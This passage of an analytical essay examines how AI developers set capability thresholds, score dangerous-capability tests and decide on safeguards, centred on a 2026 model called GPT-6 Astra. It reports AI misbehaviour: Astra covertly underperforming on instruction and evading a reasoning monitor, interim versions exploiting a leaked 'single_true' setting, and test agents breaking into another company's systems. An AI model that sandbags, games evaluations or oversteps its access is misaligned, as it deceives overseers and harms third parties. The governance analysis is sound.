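2. It describes a threat model, meaning a plausible way in which an AI model could lead to that harm. For example, someone with basic training could use the model to make a known pathogen.
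3. It states in words what the model would have to be able to do. This is the capability threshold.
4. It chooses automated tests that stand in for the ability, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed.
5. It fixes a score on each test in advance, as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. This is the indicative threshold.
6. Staff compile the scores in a report. An internal committee weighs them with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or needs closer study.

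Each step makes the danger easier to measure but weakens the link to the original harm. A test score can be precise, but linking it to thousands of deaths requires several assumptions. One assumption, which OpenAI itself calls a hypothesis, is that would-be attackers fail mainly because they can't troubleshoot laboratory work.

The need to measure a danger also affects whether it gets a threshold. OpenAI has none for nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders can't fully study the subject without classified information.

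### Words that leave room for judgment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model counts as Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and develop zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's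 maker doesn't yet know about.

"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Hardened" applies to any system with strengthened defences, including both a carefully configured office server and a browser with several layers of isolation. The word "reasonably" accounts for part of the difference between the High and Critical thresholds.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, finds a similar gap in the High threshold for biology, which covers helping "novices" create known threats. The threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose 50 novices a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and all would fail without AI. If the model enables 0.01% of them, one succeeds every 200 years, whereas if it enables all of them, 50 succeed every year. The critique also objects to the word "automating" in the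 cyber threshold, because a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it replaced them.

These phrases are as vague as the firearms examiners' "sufficient agreement", and researchers have no large set of cases to measure how consistently OpenAI applies them.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm and lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less severe harm.

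| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at a severe scale. A tracked level covers lesser harm |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Can stand in for the few specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | No separate level |
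| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Can change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Two levels: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI |
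| Loss of control | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its own situation |

Anthropic runs cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 even though this policy has no cyber threshold, so a developer can use a refusal filter that no capability threshold requires.

Developers also need a baseline for measuring "help". OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past makes sense because if developers compared each model with last year's, every release could add a little help and none would ever reach the threshold.

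Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the rate of progress, is the closest to a numerical one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the year's gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A reader who took "double" to mean 18 would put the threshold far lower. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected wording that could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, which needn't double progress, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Applying the corrected threshold still requires judgment, because the doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

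The two companies also differ in how they seek early warning. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis. If that analysis finds the model still far from the danger, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold. The tracked levels, added in April 2026, are a second kind of early warning. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which Google DeepMind updated when it added these levels, says they help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

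Anthropic once had a warning margin called the "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale between a warning and the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Staff couldn't predict buffers confidently with their techniques, so they had used observation and rough predictions instead. The current policy relies on risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable.

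### Where the numbers come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives indicative thresholds for four tests of the High level in biology. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
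| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

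For the last test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model must find and correct the mistake.

The 36.4% threshold is based on the scores of only 12 people. If they are a random sample of such scientists, a 90% range for the true 80th percentile runs from about the middle of the group to its best scorer. Testing another dozen could easily have moved the threshold by several points. Astra passed it by 12 points, so the uncertainty may not matter here, but it would for a model that scored 38%. Using the 80th percentile rather than the median is a judgment, since no experiment has shown that a novice becomes dangerous when the adviser reaches that rank.

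Human scores provide a natural comparison for setting thresholds. But the tests for the Critical level require predictions that scientists don't normally make unaided, so OpenAI had to set those thresholds another way.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best score from any version of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble well | Rank correlation of 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein, SHP2 | R² of 0.60 | 0.40 |
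| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | Composite score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

In the SHP2 test, the model sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the rest. Its predictions are scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting it was difficult. It wrote that the thresholds for the coronavirus and evolution tests, which drew on a survey of the same size, were also difficult to set.

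The surveyed experts had no dangerous model to compare with a safe one, so their figure of 0.60 is an estimate of where danger might begin on a harmless stand-in task. OpenAI justifies the test by arguing that designing a new threat is harder than filling in missing measurements for a well-studied protein, so a model that does badly at the easier task probably can't do the harder one. That argument is reasonable within limits, and it makes a low score more informative than a high one.

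### Why one crossed line does not settle the finding

If refusals count as correct answers, Astra passed the line on three of the four High tests and clearly missed it on the other. OpenAI has no rule that passing two or three tests is enough to rate a model High. Under its 2025 framework, the finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If no score crosses its line, the committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold. If one does, the committee can order deeper research, such as a study of whether novices do better in a real laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

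Whether Astra reached the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals and partial answers are scored. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. The threshold was 48 correct answers, or 80%. Astra's score is 63% if the 16 count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. For most of the Critical tests, OpenAI avoided this problem by also testing a version of the model that it hadn't trained to refuse.

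A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can't pass a hard test by accident but can fail one for many reasons, such as poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The critique of that framework argues that developers need a ceiling, and could get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better the model would do with more effort. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention such a buffer.

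The model might also do badly on purpose. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can underperform covertly, not that it is inclined to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance, so any score below a threshold is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

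### Saturated, flawed and retired tests

A test is saturated when capable models all score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. OpenAI dropped two cybersecurity tests for this reason before it assessed Astra. Astra passed three of the four High biology tests, and OpenAI is considering dropping two of those three as well. Saturated scores can't show how far past the threshold Astra is, or whether the next model is any better, but they don't mean that Astra lacks the ability.

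A model's perfect score can also depend on what it remembers from training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

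OpenAI also retired two of its three tests for Critical biology. In one, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The fact that exactly one would bind was supposed to be hidden from the model, but the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true", which some interim versions of Astra detected. With that information, guessing at random would score 20% on average. The indicative threshold was 30%, and Astra itself scored zero.

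The other retired test required models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and software graded the designs. A model that learned the grading software's mistakes could have scored well without producing DNA that binds in a laboratory. OpenAI had set the threshold at a 90% win rate against a freely available design program. Astra won 11% of the time and Sol won 14%.

A survey of 20 outside experts had informed both of these thresholds. Replacing the tests required new surveys and new thresholds, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the new thresholds are harder or easier to reach. OpenAI reported the old tests one last time beside the new ones, which helps with the comparison. The change did not affect the finding this time, because Astra was below every Critical biology threshold, old and new.

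### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The biology tests had numerical thresholds, but for cybersecurity, OpenAI's system card reports many scores without indicative thresholds. Its first Critical finding therefore depended on how people interpreted the evidence.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal testing and the opinions of experts that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model's network access, encrypted its weights, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused any internal use that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

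On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring used about 20% more computing power. In the breach, a separate incident that did not involve Astra, agents taking an OpenAI cyber test broke into another company's systems.

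On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it quoted the definition in the same words as the 2025 framework. The strongest evidence came from two trials in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions:

- In a widely used browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. It needed 29 hours to break a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.
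- In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A strict reader could say this evidence does not amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", since OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system, and the model did not breach Irregular's hardest targets. OpenAI chose a looser, more cautious reading. The definition is vague enough that the same evidence could have supported the opposite finding.

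OpenAI released the model on September 3 with added safeguards, despite the finding. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described partial pauses but no complete halt. It restarted its largest delayed training run on August 28, four days before the finding, and by September 1 it considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

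### Who bears the burden of proof

"We cannot rule it out" is a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear, although it sounds like a report on the evidence. The table compares three rules for when to add safeguards, using illustrative cutoffs and assuming that a developer's experts agree on the probability that a model is Critical.

| Probability that the model is Critical | Act once proven (90%) | Act if more likely than not (50%) | Act unless ruled out (5%) |
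|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 70% | Wait | Act | Act |
| 95% | Act | Act | Act |

The first rule requires someone to prove the danger, whereas the last requires proof of its absence. The expected-cost rule gives a reason to prefer the last. If leaving a Critical model unprotected is 19 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, the cutoff is a 5% probability that the model is Critical. OpenAI's rule implies a numerical threshold too, but OpenAI hasn't said how low the probability must be to count as ruled out.

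On August 7, doubt about Astra counted against the model, whereas forensic laboratories usually let doubt favour the suspect. When a fingerprint examiner answers "inconclusive", nobody treats the suspect as identified.

The rule also gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly, because it must act unless it can rule the danger out. If it had to act only on proof, it could avoid acting by running few tests and so finding few dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked this way in 2025, when a model could keep the lighter safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind uses the rule in its definition of the tracked level for stealth, which a model reaches when its abilities are such that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

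Ruling out that a model has crossed a capability threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that the decision required judgments "more subjective than we would like". If this continues, developers will be unable to rule out crossing any threshold for any new model, and the rule will no longer distinguish between models.

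Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. Under this approach, the developer has to make a case for safety whether or not the model crosses the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues.

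### The argument over numbers

Two of the companies in METR's comparison, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft argues that thresholds stated in words offer flexibility while the science is young. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Astra is already at the highest cyber level on OpenAI's 2025 scale, so a company using that scale would have to add a higher level to follow this rule.

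The best argument for numerical thresholds is that outsiders can check them and a company can't easily reinterpret them after seeing the result. Astra's results support this. The system card shows that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology even though it missed one of four thresholds. In cybersecurity, readers can see that Sol scored lower than Astra but not how close Sol came to Critical, because there is no number to compare its score with. A critic of the 2025 framework makes a related complaint about safeguards. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without stating how much assurance would be sufficient, so the critic thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

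The case against numerical thresholds is that the tests become less useful over time and the figures look more exact than they are. Examples include the 36.4% figure, which was based on 12 scientists, and the leaked "single_true". Anthropic now writes that it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A number can also remain in place after it can no longer be applied, as the sixfold buffer did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the policy's 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

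The evidence from Astra suggests using scores to trigger a closer look, which they can do reliably. The developer can then be required to explain publicly why crossing a threshold did or didn't lead to a finding. A score is much less convincing as the finding itself, since one lucky memory or one badly named setting can change it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold would concern how much harm to expect once the model is in use, with its safeguards. Return to the 50 novices a year, and suppose that the model would enable 2% of those it helped, while safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get that help. The expected number of successful attacks is

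50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year,

or one every 20 years. If society will tolerate one in 1,000 years, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of attempts. A capability threshold covers only the 2%.

A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, and it could help companies judge when better safeguards make a more capable model acceptable. But estimated risk rises in proportion to the number of people who would try to cause harm, and nobody knows whether that number is 5, 50 or 500 a year. The EU code reflects this difficulty by requiring companies to define their tiers by capability and allowing them to add risk estimates.

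Developers have moved towards assessing risk but have not set a numerical limit on it. Setting one would require a company or government to announce how many expected deaths it would accept. Anthropic's risk reports analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind assesses whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", taking into account the safeguards, the scale of the release, past incidents and what other companies' models can already do. It concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

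## Who may decide, and how much discretion they have

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives or internal councils decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but each company gives its board a different role in the decision.

### Decision rights at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, has the last word. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), makes recommendations. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI divides the work like this:

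| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test a model and report on its abilities and safeguards | Staff |
| Assess whether it crosses a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient | SAG, as a recommendation |
| Accept the remaining risk and approve or refuse release | Chief executive or designate |
| Oversee these decisions | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Reverse a decision | The board |
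| Report a suspected breach of the framework | Any employee |
| Review proposed changes to the framework | SAG, as a recommendation |
| Approve those changes | Chief executive or designate |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) isn't very independent. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, so it could drop a member who often recommended delay. Leadership also picks the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

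Leadership can also decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by stalling. That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could delay shutting a model down, but it also lets leadership release a model without the SAG. OpenAI could have limited this power to adding safeguards or stopping work.

OpenAI chose a more cautious default for alerts during training than for releases, which can go ahead before a SAG review is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. It expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

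The board can reverse a decision, but a release doesn't need the board's approval first. The directors review a decision only if they choose to, and they rely on what leadership and staff report to them.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses the risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains. The 2025 framework sets no minimum staffing for the work, so OpenAI could shrink the team without changing anyone's formal powers.

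### Decision rights at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, jointly decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. Before going ahead with a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The two executives could propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust.

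Anthropic's executives needed the board's consent to rewrite their own rule, while OpenAI's executives can make the change themselves and the board can reverse it afterward. A busy or poorly informed board is more likely to notice a change that needs its approval.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was vaguer. It required "appropriate" governance bodies to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and listed three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or". An outsider couldn't tell from this which council would decide, or what would happen if two disagreed. Google DeepMind has also published less about who approves changes to the framework.

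In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR found that all three developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Boards now have some formal powers, but outsiders mostly advise. At OpenAI, for instance, the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to, and the experts have no vote.

### Who sets a filter's cutoff

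Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the person or committee that sets the cutoff of an individual refusal filter. Anthropic's researchers have explained how they searched for cutoffs within a false-alarm limit, but not who approved the limit. Anthropic writes only that "we can adjust" the size of the safety margin and that "we" made it larger for Fable 5, where "we" could mean an engineer, a product manager or the chief executive.

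OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard should meet. The SAG then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The SAG probably sees how well a filter performs, but that doesn't mean it chooses the filter's cutoff.

The rules for later changes are even less clear. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how a model is deployed means the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. A change that halved the filter's catch rate should qualify. Moving a cutoff from 0.70 to 0.72 probably wouldn't, and neither would five more moves of the same size, although together they could let through many more attacks. OpenAI also promises formal approval and records for changes to its systems, with several approvers for "critical infrastructure", but it doesn't say whether a filter's cutoff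 counts.

The companies could easily publish more about this. They could give the job title of the person who approves a cutoff without revealing to attackers where the cutoff is.

### Judging whether a case meets the rule

Even when a rule's wording is settled, someone has to decide whether the facts fit it. Using the same definition of Critical throughout, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to finding that it was between August 6 and September 1, 2026.

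That August, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety.

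Both decisions may have been right, since the models and safeguards differed. But each company had a large commercial interest in the question it was judging, and the phrase "if we felt" contains no criterion that an outsider could measure.

### Making exceptions for people

A developer can also keep the same rule but apply it differently to different users. Before wider release, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the early access as a chance for businesses to fix vulnerabilities and compares it with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

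In a similar arrangement for biology, OpenAI began offering less restricted versions of its models to vetted life-science organisations in 2025, deciding on each application separately. OpenAI also makes exceptions that tighten the limits, for accounts it considers higher-risk.

The expected-cost rule supports some exceptions. Suppose 10% of anonymous accounts' requests for a working exploit are malicious, but only 0.1% of vetted security firms' requests are. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1% chance that the request is malicious, so the developer should block the anonymous user's request and help the firm, even if the two requests are identical.

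However, vetted users often get a more capable version, which makes a miss more harmful. If a miss is 1,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the developer should refuse the vetted firm too. A good access programme therefore needs to get safer as the version it offers gets more capable.

Access based on trust is hard to test. OpenAI suggests measuring filters with methods such as expert attacks and public bounties for jailbreaks, but its only suggested test for trust-based access is to widen the group gradually while watching for abuse. This may reveal careless or openly malicious users, but a patient attacker could behave well for months. Someone who steals an account also gets all the trust its real owner earned.

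Vetting also burdens honest people. A large security company can prove who it is and what it does more easily than an independent researcher who looks for flaws in their spare time. Anthropic's current block on penetration testing with Fable 5 avoids choosing between professionals only by refusing that work to nearly all of them.

### Handing the setting to the customer

Google and Microsoft let business customers adjust some of the content filters on the models they sell. As of 2025, Microsoft's Azure service rated hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content by severity, and blocked medium- and high-severity content by default. Customers could choose a stricter or looser level, but needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off.

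Google's Gemini service for developers offered similar levels based on the probability that content was unsafe. Developers could choose how high the probability had to be before the filter blocked the content, but they couldn't turn off some protections, including those for child safety.

Scoring messages by probability and scoring them by severity can lead to different decisions. If one message is almost certainly a mild insult and another has a 10% chance of being a serious threat, a filter based on probability is more likely to block the insult, while one based on severity may block the threat. The expected-cost rule requires both probability and severity.

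Letting customers set thresholds makes sense when they know their users and bear most of the consequences of a mistake. A crime-fiction publisher may want descriptions of violence that a children's game must exclude, and each will hear complaints if it chooses badly. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm would fall on people who are not customers. A business has little reason to accept more false alarms to protect strangers, so developers have good reason to keep control of the thresholds for such requests.

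### Changing the rule at OpenAI

The power to rewrite the rule gives the widest discretion. OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it limits development and release by level of risk and sets up the preparedness team and the SAG. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said under that framework that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

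The 2025 revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels and allowed a model with High capability to go on sale if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI had already been taking safeguards into account by repeating its capability tests with them in place, so the change is smaller than it sounds. It now called those repeated tests a flawed approach and promised to assess each safeguard separately. The new method may well be better, but leadership has more discretion in judging whether risk is "sufficiently" reduced than it had when a model needed a particular score.

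OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had already reached medium risk in that area, so rising one more level could have blocked a release under the old rule. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. That is plausible, but OpenAI dropped the limit as its models were approaching it.

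OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, but OpenAI still calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no usable threshold for it.

The same 2025 revision let OpenAI adjust its own safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

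- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The best argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use the rival's model instead. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 60%. OpenAI's false alarms would still affect its customers, while most attackers would use the rival's model. The last condition also prevents two companies that both follow it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may let its safeguards become weaker than the other's.

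But the condition ties OpenAI's minimum to a less careful competitor's level. In this example, it would allow any level above 60%, provided the other conditions held. The word "meaningfully" is also a problem if several companies use similar clauses. If five of them in turn each raise the overall risk by 3%, and each calls its own increase too small to matter, the total rises by about 16%. Leadership decides whether the conditions hold, although public acknowledgement would at least let critics challenge the decision.

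### The 2026 rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced the rewrite 12 days after concluding that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

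OpenAI therefore applied the old definition to Astra while preparing a new framework. Keeping the definition fixed during the case was sensible because it prevented the company from changing the threshold to get the answer it wanted. The safeguards were less settled, and on September 28, after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new safety documentation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

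OpenAI's legal commitments may make some future changes harder. The top cyber tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, so if OpenAI loosened only the Preparedness Framework, the stricter wording would remain in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI would have to present any material update to the latter to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its justification within 30 days. Both bodies receive such updates "for oversight", which may not mean that they have to approve them.

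### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy has also changed in substance. It used to require evidence that a model was far enough from the next threshold, and now relies on regular risk reports. Case-by-case reports can address dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but they make it harder to say in advance what would require the company to stop.

Some revisions, such as Anthropic's April 2026 clarification of its threshold for AI research, only correct mistakes. If a company could never change its rules, it would have to keep applying badly worded ones. A change deserves the most suspicion when it relaxes a requirement that the company is about to meet or break.

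### A score that judgment may only raise

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise this level if, for instance, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open problem.

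A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low ratings. The floor stops managers from lowering a severe score after seeing it. A decision to raise a score is more believable because it usually makes the company look worse.

The protection is weaker earlier in the process, because people also judge the four scores. If they score the first one zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however widely it works. The fingerprint rule had a similar weakness, since the examiner who had to reach sixteen points also counted them.

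The floor also prevents reviewers from correcting scores that are too high. Suppose the formula rates 10 of every 100 jailbreaks too high. If reviewers could lower scores, they might correct 8 of those 10 but also wrongly lower 4 scores that were right. In this example, the floor prevents 4 jailbreaks from being underrated but leaves 8 more overrated, so it is the better rule if underrating a jailbreak is more than twice as bad as overrating it. That seems likely for severe cyberattacks but may not be true for minor jailbreaks.

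Overrating jailbreaks can affect ordinary users if a developer responds by making its filter stricter. A filter that starts out blocking 0.05% of harmless requests would end up blocking 0.31% if the developer raised that rate by a fifth after each of ten alarming jailbreaks and never lowered it. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the number of wrongly blocked requests would rise from 5,000 to about 31,000 a day.

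Anthropic's scale allows a rating to fall over time, because reviewers measure the first score against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has also loosened filters, as with Fable 5's biology classifier. A developer that adopts a floor for individual ratings could set a fixed date for reviewing the stricter filter, so that a temporary restriction doesn't become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

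### The case for rules and the case for discretion

In law, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the decision to a police officer and perhaps a court. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide the answer in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because someone has to decide it each time. Rules are therefore the better choice for similar decisions that come up often.

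This supports a numerical cutoff for a filter, which makes millions of decisions a day, and more room for judgment on capability thresholds, which a developer applies to a few models a year. It also supports putting a lot of effort into choosing the cutoff, because the filter will constantly repeat any mistake in it.

For capability thresholds, the strongest argument for rules is that a company can commit itself before it knows what it will have to give up. OpenAI's partial pause in August, which Fortune (2026) describes as its first over safety concerns, fell short of the halt promised in its framework. Without the rule, nobody could have compared the company's actions with its promise. Rules also make favouritism easier to spot, because two people with the same facts should get the same answer.

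The strongest argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every case, and following a rule to the letter can defeat its purpose. Halting all work on Astra might also have stopped the research OpenAI needed to make the model safer. OpenAI instead moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first. One could reasonably defend that choice even if the written rule was stricter.

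The administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis argued in 1969 that officials' discretion is often necessary, but that the law should confine, structure and check it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit confines discretion, because staff may use their judgment but can't keep the activity running indefinitely while they decide. A similar rule for capability thresholds could require a pause whenever a score crosses one, and let leadership end the pause only by publishing its reasons. That would keep most of the benefit of judgment and make an inconvenient result harder to ignore.

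### Which decisions someone can review afterwards

How much freedom a company should have also depends on whether anyone can later find out how it used that freedom, and some decisions are much easier to reconstruct than others.

| Decision | What a reviewer could examine | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
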